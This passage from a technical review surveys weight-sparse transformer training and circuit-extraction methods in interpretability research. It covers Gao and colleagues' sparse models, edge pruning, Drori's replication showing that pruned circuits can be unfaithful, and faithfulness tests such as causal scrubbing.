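Other recent theorems concern the function a network computes or what its parts represent, but they don't determine how the parts connect. *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2025) proves that a similar posterior concentrates on the right function, which both wirings in the five-weight example compute. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives conditions under which each neuron encodes exactly one of the hidden variables that generated the data, up to order and positive scaling. The activations must be non-negative, the number of neurons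 must equal the number of hidden variables, and the network must have the least total activity among those that minimise the loss. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses a constraint on an average L0 count to identify the directions that represent concepts, again up to order and scaling.

### What the proofs cover and what training returns

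| Work | What it selects | Solution that the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yamada and colleagues | Inputs | Optimum of an ideal objective |
| Dinh and Ho | Inputs | Global minimum on the data |
| Du and colleagues | Inputs | What the algorithm computes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Regions of an input curve | Highest point of the posterior |
| Sun and colleagues | Connections | Whole posterior, or a local peak that dominates it |
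| *Complete or Sparse* | Neurons | Global minimum |
| *Sparse Shift Autoencoders* | Concept directions | Exact solution of a constrained problem |

Sun and colleagues come closest to covering ordinary training of a network's connections. They prove that a single local peak of the posterior, which gradient descent might find, can be used in place of the whole distribution if nearly all the posterior probability lies around that peak. Nobody can check this condition for a large network, so they train ten times from different starting points and choose the result with the best score, which favours peaks that are both high and wide.

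The error in this approximation is of order $r^4/n$, where $r$ is the number of true connections and $n$ is the number of observations. In the paper's simulation, $r=10$ and $n=10^4$, so this ratio is 1. The approximated quantities are probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless there unless its constant factor is small, and the paper doesn't give that constant. For a network with 1,000 true connections, $n$ would have to be far above a trillion to make the ratio small.

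The approach of Du and colleagues needs no such approximation, but their formula determines $W_1$ only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix, which mixes the first layer's neurons together. Zero columns stay zero, so the formula can still identify the relevant inputs, but it can't recover the connections between those inputs and individual neurons.

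## Training a transformer with most weights held at zero

Sun and colleagues' theorem about recovering a network's connections assumes that essentially only one set of connections fits the data. Nobody can check this assumption for a language model, so the case for weight-sparse transformers depends on experiments with trained models, mainly those of Gao and colleagues.

### The training step

The models follow the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates, or channels. The training text is Python code written by larger OpenAI models, and part of it is deliberately simple and repetitive.

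Each training step has two stages. First, AdamW updates every weight. This is a widely used form of gradient descent that scales each weight's update using running averages of its recent gradients. The program then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero:

$$W\leftarrow H_k(W+\Delta W).$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the AdamW update, and $H_k$ keeps the $k$ largest entries. If the limit is 1 weight in 1,000, $H_k$ keeps 1,000 of the million entries in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

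Training starts with a dense network. The number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training (or the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest models), then stays at its target. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Gao and colleagues found that sparser networks need larger updates, so they multiplied the usual learning rate by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, which raises the rate about 32-fold when the L0 norm falls 1,000-fold. Without this adjustment, they found no benefit in starting dense.

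A weight that the program sets to zero can become nonzero again. AdamW still computes an update for it, and the program keeps the weight if that update makes it larger than the smallest weight currently kept. Suppose a matrix can keep two weights, which are currently 0.30 and 0.05. A third weight replaces the second if one update takes it from 0 to 0.06. If each update takes it only to 0.02, the program resets it to zero every time, even if a hundred such updates without resets would have made it the most useful weight in the matrix. Starting with a dense matrix reduces this problem, because every weight has a chance to grow before the limit tightens.

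The models also have mild activation sparsity. Wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes an intermediate value or writes a result, only the largest quarter of the activations stay nonzero. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between circuit size and the model's general performance, but too much made it worse.

One component is deliberately dense, an exception to the rule that most weights are zero. It is a table of 2,048 by 2,048 entries, about 4.2 million in all, that adjusts the prediction of the next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow each other. Each entry is easy to interpret.

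### An L0 constraint without gates

This procedure caps the number of nonzero weights, which is the constrained form of the L0 problem. The training loss has no L0 penalty and the weights have no gates, so a finished model is exactly as sparse as it was in the last part of training. Gao and colleagues also tried hard concrete gates on a small language-modelling task. Strong penalties often switched off all of a model's weights, so the researchers changed how the penalty worked and how the gates were initialised. The gated models still had a slightly higher loss than the capped ones at every level of sparsity. Since gates are sensitive to training settings, results from one small task don't show which method is better in general.

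The ceiling applies to each matrix separately, and every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. Best-subset selection has no such restriction. Suppose two matrices each have 1,000 entries and can keep 1 percent of them, or 10. If the best network with 20 connections has 15 in the first matrix and 5 in the second, this method can't return it. The method would have to drop five useful connections from the first matrix and could add five less useful ones to the second.

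Another rule generally keeps at least four nonzero weights in each neuron and attention channel, so that fewer neurons stop working altogether. Gao and colleagues report that this rule increases the loss, and suspect that it keeps some irrelevant neurons working. Because the program ranks weights by magnitude, which ones it keeps also depends on how the network scales each neuron, as in the earlier ReLU example. Some of the surviving connections may therefore reflect the training rules more than the task.

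The convergence proof for iterative hard thresholding doesn't apply here, partly because the loss is non-convex. The proof also assumes plain gradient steps of limited size on the whole dataset, with $k$ fixed. But AdamW rescales each weight's step, each gradient comes from a small batch of text, and $k$ falls for much of training, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

### Circuit sizes on 20 tasks

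Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must write `.add` or `+=` after a variable's name, depending on whether the variable is a set or a string.

For each task, they trained an on/off mask to find the smallest set of nodes that could reach a loss of 0.15 with all the others ablated. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86 percent. They measured each circuit's size by its number of edges and averaged the sizes across tasks.

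They then compared a sparse model with a dense one that had the same pretraining loss, so the two were equally good at predicting general Python code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, and the ratio was similar when they changed the target loss.

Part of this gap could come from counting edges while removing only whole nodes. If 20 channels feed 20 neurons in a dense model, the circuit has 400 edges, even if most of them contribute nothing to the task. In a sparse model, most of those edges don't exist. Gao and colleagues agree that removing edges directly would be better. In a partial replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse models in most comparisons. Drori also questions whether the masks find what the model really uses.

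Circuit size and pretraining loss depend on a model's width as well as its sparsity. At a fixed width, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but increased the loss. When Gao and colleagues widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the circuits became smaller and the loss fell. A wider model has more possible places for the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them. Training on more text also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

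To test whether the circuits were necessary, the researchers deleted each circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact. Performance on the tasks became much worse, which is evidence that the rest of the network doesn't contain a complete backup for the task. The result doesn't show that the circuit works the same way on its own as it does inside the full model, because deleting a part that detects quotation marks would harm any mechanism that depends on that part.

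### Closing a string

Gao and colleagues interpreted the circuits for three tasks by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that seemed simple, so the results may be better than an inspector could usually expect.

The simplest one closes strings and has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in three steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
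2. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type. An attention head multiplies a query from the current token by a key from each token so far, turns the products into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the tokens' values. Here the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value.
3. The head's output is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one, which makes the matching closing mark more likely.

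Suppose the query times the key is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for ten other tokens. The opening mark then gets an attention weight of $e^5/(e^5+10)$, or about 0.94. If its value is 1 for a double mark and $-1$ for a single one, and the other tokens have value 0, the head outputs about 0.94 for a double mark and $-0.94$ for a single one.

This explanation treats the query as a constant. Gao and colleagues tested this by holding the query constant across all the training text, not just the task. The loss rose by 0.000026, less than a fifth of the increase from a zero ablation they used for comparison.

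Together, the two neurons, the query–key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 could matter for other behaviours, so an inspector who wanted to know everything these parts do would have to follow all 41. That is still manageable compared with a dense model with 2,048 channels, where a single MLP neuron has 4,096 edges.

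### Counting brackets

In the bracket-counting task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit that averages where one might expect it to count:

1. Opening brackets activate a detector in an early attention layer.
2. One attention head gives nearly equal weight to every token so far, so its output is the average of the detector over the text. It writes this average to a single channel of the residual stream, which represents nesting depth.
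3. A later head compares the depth with a threshold. If the depth is high enough, the head's output makes `]]` more likely.

An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. The table uses invented numbers, with a detector value of 1 for each opening bracket and a threshold of 0.075.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]`, correct |
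| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]`, correct |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]`, wrong |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]`, wrong |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two errors and then produced them. An unmatched bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list with `]]`. Long nested lists made the unpruned model answer `]`, and these errors correlated closely with the activation of the channel that represents nesting depth.

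These predictions are the best evidence so far that reading a sparse circuit can help an auditor. The researchers extracted the circuit using ordinary examples of the task, but correctly predicted from it how the full model would fail on different inputs. The predictions would probably have been wrong if the circuit worked only when isolated from the rest of the network. The results therefore support the view that this circuit is both faithful and readable.

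These results don't show that the circuit is unique. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, and nobody has established that those models use the same circuit. Different mechanisms could produce the same error. The link to the depth channel makes the explanation more convincing for the sparse model, but a circuit with different connections could write the same average to that channel.

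The two successful predictions don't show that an auditor could use the circuit to rule out a failure. That would require knowing about everything that could affect the answer, while predicting an error only requires understanding one way the model goes wrong. A tester without the circuit might also have found the long-list error by trying longer lists, though the circuit explained why length would matter. And because both predictions were about one hand-picked circuit, they can't show how often such explanations mislead.

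The description of the circuit is also simplified. A channel in the next attention layer duplicated much of what the averaging head computes, so Gao and colleagues removed it and scaled up the averaging head's output. To check this, they replaced the extra channel's activation in the full model with a linear function of the averaging head's activation. The pretraining loss rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the extra channel's activation to zero, so the simplification captures most of the channel's effect.

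The third circuit tracks whether a variable named `current` is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token that reveals its type, such as `set()`. When the name appears again, another head finds the matching copy and retrieves the type. Gao and colleagues give this as an example of a partial explanation.

The next table compares how connected the parts of the three circuits are. The last column gives the researchers' view of whether someone could find each circuit from the weights alone, without examples of the task.

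| Circuit | Parts | Edges to the rest of the network | Traceable without examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41 | Probably |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description | Unlikely |
| Tracking a variable | 7 attention channels | 100 | Possibly not |

Finding circuits without examples matters because an auditor may not know which behaviours to look for. Only the simplest circuit has much chance of being found this way.

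### Cost and scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in the units built for dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion elsewhere. Multiplying the full matrices, zeros included, uses the fast units, but if only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, about 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are by zero.

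Training is also inefficient because AdamW needs a gradient for every weight, including those at zero. Better software could reduce these inefficiencies, but Gao and colleagues conclude that networks with scattered nonzero weights can never match the efficiency of dense ones. They doubt that anyone will train leading models this way. Their main aim is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

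They also haven't been able to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Gao and colleagues still list this as a challenge in the abstract of their 2026 ICML version, as do Barez and colleagues in their November 2026 survey.

The existing sparse models still have some superposition. Some concepts, especially in the more complex tasks, are spread over several nodes that are also used for other things, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might fix this, or that a little superposition may be useful to a network.

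When the researchers announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale to larger circuits, such as those for "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions". In the paper, they write that even on optimistic assumptions, they expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, so people might need automated tools to interpret them. They also allow that some behaviour may have no simple description.

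### Bridges to dense models

An auditor usually needs to examine an existing dense model, so Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models as stand-ins for a dense one, linked to it by "bridges". Before each attention and MLP layer, a linear map, followed by a step that keeps only the largest values, converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's. A second linear map converts them back.

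The training loss rewards both accurate translation and hybrid models that start with layers from one network, cross a bridge, and finish with layers from the other. In a model with four attention layers and four MLP layers, each layer could come from either network, which gives 256 combinations. Training on all of them would take a lot of compute, so the researchers used only hybrids that switch networks once.

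They tested the bridges by changing a sparse model's activations and translating the change into the dense model. In the quotation-mark task, they chose a channel that represents the type of mark, and calculated how its activation would differ if the opening mark were single instead of double. Adding the translated difference to the dense model's activations sharply increased its probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single mark. In a second task, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. This also shifted the dense model's answer in the expected direction, but less strongly.

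These preliminary results show that some information in the sparse model corresponds to information in the dense one, but not that the dense model computes its answer with the same circuit. A translated change could alter the answer even if the two networks process the information differently, and the researchers chose both channels by hand. An auditor would also have to verify the bridge, because a faithful circuit in the sparse model is useful evidence about the dense model only if the two models match on the behaviour in question.

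It is also unclear how small a faithful stand-in could be. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) rewrites a dense one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. Many of these connections are interference, meaning that they exist only because the network passes many signals through the same few channels. One, for instance, makes "utions" more likely after the token "IN", although that sequence never occurs in the training text.

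Removing the least influential 70 percent of the connections increased the loss by only 0.01. Removing 85 percent increased it by 0.1 and still left about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would need fewer connections, but on this evidence a sparse equivalent of a dense model could have many more connections than the dense model has weights.

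Weight-sparse training avoids interference between a network's own neurons and channels, since a weight of zero carries no signal. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this the method's big advantage, but says it comes at "a terrible cost" in training.

### Weight-sparse models since 2025

OpenAI has released the model with the bracket-counting and variable-tracking circuits as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, so outsiders can check the claims about it. Later studies have mostly examined models of this kind instead of scaling them up. For example, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) uses one model from the original work and one of Drori's, with about 99 and 98 percent of their weights at zero, respectively.

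No published sparse model seems to have clearly more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 26.8 million nonzero weights. On two of their four tasks, deleting the circuit barely affected performance or improved it, so those circuits failed the necessity test.

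This suggests that the results from small Python models may not carry over, but it does not directly test the original method. Only about 68 percent of the weights were zero, the model had no activation sparsity, and Yan and colleagues selected circuits by estimating each part's influence instead of training a mask.

One proposed alternative, which needs less compute, is to approximate each weight matrix of an existing dense model by the product of two sparse matrices, $W\approx AB$. With one factor held fixed, finding the other is a regression with an L0 constraint, so this is closer to best-subset selection than training a sparse network is. The proposed solver alternates least-squares updates with hard thresholding, then fixes the positions of the nonzero entries and refits their values in one factor. But the full problem is non-convex, so the result has no certificate of optimality.

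Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2 this way and fine-tuned the nonzero values. The resulting model had about the same loss as their sparse-trained model (3.44 against 3.45) and the same number of nonzero weights, but used less than 1 percent as much text. Its circuits also passed the necessity test on all four tasks. They have so far replaced only one matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters.

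Other researchers limit activity instead of weights. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes the attention patterns of trained models sparse without increasing their pretraining loss. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons recovered at least 95 percent of the probability that the full model assigned to its answer. The median was 12 neurons.

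Those circuits have few neurons but can involve many weights. Each neuron can read from and write to all 256 channels of the residual stream, so a circuit of 12 neurons involves up to 6,144 weights, whereas the string-closing circuit has 9 edges. Each of those circuits also explains the answer to only one prompt, while the string-closing circuit covers a whole task.

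## Extracting a circuit and testing whether the model uses it

Even a weight-sparse model can have millions of connections, so researchers still have to find the few that matter for a task such as closing a string. They do this by solving a second L0 problem after training. They leave the weights unchanged, give each part of the network an on/off gate, and look for a small set of open gates that keeps the error on the task low:

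$$\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^N}\ \text{task loss}(m)+\lambda\|m\|_0 .$$

Here $m$ is the mask, $N$ is the number of parts, and closing a gate ablates its part. There are too many masks to try them all, so researchers train the mask by gradient descent, which doesn't guarantee that the resulting mask is optimal.

### Masks on nodes

Gao and colleagues put a gate on every node, down to single neurons and channels. Each gate has a parameter between −1 and 1 and is open when the parameter is positive. A closed gate fixes its node's activation at its average over the pretraining text. The researchers train the parameters with a surrogate gradient. The same gates are open for every prompt and token in a task.

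After training the mask, they search for the smallest number of nodes that reaches the target loss, which sometimes differs substantially from the number left unmasked after training. They also rescale and shift the circuit's final outputs because pruned models are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general. Tuning the settings takes 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

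The resulting circuits are much smaller than those from a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the loss. Hard concrete gates did no better. The procedure often leaves in nodes that the task doesn't need, and the researchers removed these by hand from the circuits they interpreted.

*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that automatically removes parts from circuits of attention heads and MLP layers in Qwen3 language models. It checks every deletion and stops when removing any single remaining part would make the circuit fail. The resulting circuit may not be the smallest one that works. Suppose part A can do a task alone, while parts B and C can do it only together. The program could stop at the circuit containing B and C, because removing either part breaks it, but A alone would be half the size. Coordinate descent has a similar weakness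 in regression.

### Masks on edges

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put hard concrete gates on the edges between attention heads and MLP layers. In their method, component $i$ receives

$$\sum_{j<i}\big(z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big),$$

where $z_{ji}$ is the gate on the edge from $j$ to $i$, $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the real prompt, and $\tilde y_j$ is its output on a slightly altered prompt. In one task, two friends find a mango, one of them gives it away, and the model has to name the other. The altered prompt uses different names. When a gate is at 0, component $i$ still receives a realistic signal from $j$, but the signal has no information about the right names.

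An ordinary transformer adds all earlier outputs into one stream. With gates on the edges, each component needs its own mixture of those outputs, so the program stores them separately, which takes more memory. Training did not easily reach high sparsity with edge gates alone, so the researchers added gates on nodes, each of which can close many edges at once. At the end, they round every gate to 0 or 1.

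Bhaskar and colleagues also use a different loss from Gao and colleagues. It rewards a circuit for matching the full model's probabilities, even when the model is wrong, rather than for giving the correct answer. This is closer to what an auditor wants, but it still compares only outputs.

The table compares three methods on a varied version of the names task in GPT-2 Small, all at the same circuit size of about 3.4 percent of all edges. It shows the divergence between each circuit's predictions and the full model's, where 0 is a perfect match. ACDC removes edges one at a time and checks the effect of each removal, while EAP uses gradients to estimate the importance of every edge at once.

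| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* presents a later method that uses gradient estimates to narrow the search before pruning edges. It is 46 percent faster than the methods it was compared with.

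Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. This is the most direct evidence that a learned mask can find the correct circuit, because the correct circuits were known in advance. But the compiled networks had only two and three layers, and a trained network probably has more redundant and overlapping parts.

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B on a task of evaluating true-or-false expressions. A circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges had an accuracy of 79.25 percent, compared with 82 percent for the full model. Despite the similar accuracy, the circuit agreed with the full model on only 90 percent of examples. If every answer was either true or false, only the full model was right on about 6 percent of examples, and only the circuit was right on about 4 percent.

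A second circuit, for prompts with worked examples, had 1,464 edges and shared 653 of them with the first. The shared edges alone reached 72.5 percent accuracy on the original prompts, which suggests the model uses much of the same mechanism in both settings. But Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a circuit whose outputs match the model's perfectly can misrepresent how the model computes them.

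### Enough for the task after ablation

A mask selects parts that are sufficient for a task once everything else is ablated, but the intact model may work differently. Suppose three nodes add 3, 2 and −4 to the model's score for the correct answer, for a total of 1. A circuit containing only the first node scores 3. It is smaller than the model's mechanism and better at the task, but it omits the second node, which also raises the score, and the third, which lowers it.

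Arora and colleagues measure faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a score such as the one above, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node ablated. A perfect circuit has a value of 1. In the example, if ablating everything gives a score of 0, the value is 3, which at least reveals the problem. If the other two nodes had contributed 4 and −4, the value would be exactly 1, and the measure would show nothing wrong.

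A sufficient circuit may also be only one of several routes to the same answer. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in their sparse-activation model by ablating each circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. Ablating circuits of 20 neurons reduced the probability of the original answer to a fifth or less for 11 of 16 prompts. For some of the other prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but much of the probability remained after ablation, so the model had other routes to the answer.

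Regression doesn't have this problem, because the analyst selects variables to explain the data, and there is no intact model for the selection to misdescribe. In a network, the search over masks can create a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use. Earlier work on vision tasks found masks that gave good performance even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. This result led Drori to test whether the circuits from weight-sparse transformers describe what the models do.

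### Drori's replication

Drori trained weight-sparse models on simple English stories and pruned them for three tasks. In the first, the model completes a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "he" or "she". In the second, the sentence has two names, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the model must choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. In the third, the model ends a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

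On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller factor. The circuits also looked readable. For example, one node in the two-name task was positive when the first name was female and made "him" less likely.

Drori then changed the first task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still produced a circuit with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size carries some information. But a circuit with a few dozen nodes and a low loss is weak evidence that the model had a mechanism for the task before pruning. As a control, auditors could report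 how large a circuit the same procedure needs for a nonsense rule the model never learned.

Other tests compared the circuit's internal computation with the full model's. In the full model, an attention head in one of the "he" or "she" circuits attends from the last token to the name. The circuit lacks the nodes that produce this attention pattern, so the head gives equal weight to every token. The head still works because its only remaining value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Someone reading the circuit would wrongly conclude that the model averages over the sentence instead of looking up the name.

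Some nodes also changed their meaning:

- One node in a two-name circuit was negative on female names after pruning. In the full model, it was positive on male names.
- Another node indicated the gender of the first name at the end of the prompt, but only after pruning. In the full model, its value there didn't depend on that name.
- A node in a punctuation circuit separated questions from statements after pruning. In the full model, its value at the end of a sentence did not predict which kind it was.

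These failures are worse for an auditor than a missing part, because the circuit's description is clear and testable but false of the deployed model. Anyone can easily detect them by comparing a node's activations before and after pruning.

### Two rules that fit the same prompts

The most telling test used the two-name task. Every prompt that Drori used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The two rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender. The largest model got 89 percent of opposite-gender prompts right and 81 percent of same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used the first rule.

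Drori pruned this model 100 times, with different starting masks and data orders. In 77 runs the circuit met the target loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the correct answer a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, so they had the wrong rule. Other runs with identical settings found circuits that behaved quite differently on the same prompts, so the method failed on stability as well as faithfulness.

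Best-subset selection would have the same difficulty with these data. The gender of the first name and the opposite of the second name's gender are identical columns, so the identifiability margin is zero. Unlike a statistician limited to these data, an auditor can write same-gender prompts and see what the full model does. But the auditor must first notice that the two rules coincide, which is easy with two names and much harder with a complex behaviour.

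### How normalisation helps a small circuit

Before a transformer computes its final output, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Drori found that this step, called layer normalisation, lets a few nodes produce a signal that normally takes many. Suppose twenty nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the correct answer and the stream has a size of 10, so the normalised signal is 1. Two of those nodes would ordinarily supply 0.1, but if pruning also shrinks the stream to a size of 1, they supply 1.

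To prevent this, Drori ran the full model first, saved the numbers it divided by during normalisation, and used them in the pruned model. With normalisation frozen, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach a given loss. They did better on same-gender prompts in the largest model but worse in a smaller one, which Drori found surprising. This is possibly because all 100 runs for each model used the same tuned settings, so a lucky or unlucky choice could have affected all of them.

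### What the failures imply

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and says the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. A better method might extract faithful circuits from the same models. It is not yet known whether those circuits would still be smaller than the ones in dense models, and that size difference is the original evidence for sparse training.

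Drori's experiments also differ from the original work in a way that may have made failures more common. Gao and colleagues replaced ablated nodes with their averages, while Drori mostly set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Drori now thinks averages might have been more faithful, though they would have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". Gao and colleagues also used their bracket-counting circuit to correctly predict errors of the unpruned model, and Drori's failures don't cast doubt on that result. Their other circuits, including most of those in the size comparison, have not been tested this way.

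A circuit's edge count can fall without the computation becoming any simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) studied vision transformers that were trained densely and then pruned. At 70 and 90 percent sparsity, the circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than those of the dense model. But pruning that many weights would by itself leave any fixed set of nodes with about 3.3 and 10 times fewer weights, and the circuits did not take up a smaller share of the remaining weights. This doesn't contradict the results for models trained to be sparse, and Drori's counts of nodes avoid the problem.

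### Random and adversarial ablation

A researcher who works on splitting up model weights replied to Drori, reporting similar problems and blaming them on ablating everything outside the circuit at once. A large network nearly always has important nodes whose effects cancel. In the earlier example with contributions of 4 and −4, ablating both nodes leaves the score unchanged, so a mask can drop both even though each affects the score.

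The suggested remedy is to ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit. If each of the two nodes is ablated with probability one half, the test removes exactly one of them half the time, and the score then changes by 4. A stricter, adversarial version uses a second optimiser to find the subset whose ablation does the most damage. If a circuit passes this test, that is much stronger evidence that the rest of the network doesn't matter. According to the reply, this would also make freezing the normalisation unnecessary.

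Without limits, the adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on a particular input. The researcher's method therefore limits the adversary to one set of nodes for a whole batch of inputs. Nobody has yet reported results from such a test on Drori's circuits or those of Gao and colleagues.

### Causal scrubbing

Random ablation tests only whether the nodes outside a circuit matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, also tests the explanation of the nodes inside it. The researcher first writes down what each important node is supposed to represent. The program then makes every replacement that ought to be harmless if the explanation is right:

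1. It replaces the activation of an important node with that node's activation on another input that has the same value of the feature. If a neuron is supposed to signal only whether a string opened with a double quotation mark, its activation can come from any other text with a double mark.
2. It replaces the activations of unimportant nodes with their activations on a random input.
3. It repeats this for the inputs of each important node, and so on back to the start of the network.

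If the explanation is complete, the model should perform as well as before. Real activations are better than averages because an average may be a value that never occurs. A node that is 1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest averages 0, and later layers may respond unpredictably to 0.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. A broad explanation of two parts of the mechanism recovered 88 percent of the model's performance, and a more detailed explanation of the whole mechanism recovered 72 percent. They also tested the standard explanation of induction, in which the model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, on a two-layer language model. That explanation recovered only 35 percent, but adding several pathways it leaves out raised the figure to 86 percent.

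Gao and colleagues' circuits do not fully pass these tests. In their early results, replacing the unimportant nodes with random activations hurt performance much more than replacing them with averages. Swapping activations that supposedly mean the same thing worked for only some tasks. They argue that averages aren't so bad, since pushing a model into unusual states should usually hurt performance and so make a circuit look worse than it is. Drori's nonsense task shows that this argument isn't reliable, at least with zero ablation, because a search over many masks will pick out the unusual states that happen to help.

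Gao and colleagues have a better argument against replacing a node's activation with its activation on a matched prompt, as Edge Pruning does. In their variable-tracking task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the replacement changes nothing at a node that carries the name. This test would therefore miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. Replacing the activation with its average over the pretraining text reveals that part.

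Causal scrubbing can also pass a wrong explanation. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, so it couldn't distinguish the two rules on Drori's opposite-gender prompts either. It can also overrate an explanation that omits nodes whose only effect on the chosen examples is to suppress the right answer.

One author later described the work's main contribution as negative results, which led the group to abandon interpretability research a few months later. The author thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that researchers should judge methods by their performance on practical tasks. Another participant in the discussion replied that the method had been useful on small models, and that an explanation of how one network does modular arithmetic had held up well. This suggests that the faithfulness check is feasible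 for simple mechanisms, but that no explanation has yet passed it for the behaviours auditors care about most.

### When two circuits count as the same

An auditor who repeats an extraction also needs a way to tell whether the results agree. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs and compared circuits from a dense model and one with 75 percent of its weights at zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

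The overlap was 0.666, or about eight heads in common. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by head number, so the same heads tended to appear on both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, keeping the circuits and scores the same, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head.

They also grouped the connections by layer and type and compared the ten highest-scoring groups. The overlap was 0.163, against 0.155 for groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores. Low overlap between two separately trained models doesn't show that either circuit is wrong, since one can renumber the heads in a layer without changing what the model computes. High overlap can also be uninformative. When they extracted circuits repeatedly from the same model, the overlap was about 0.8, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 expected from random choices of the same size.

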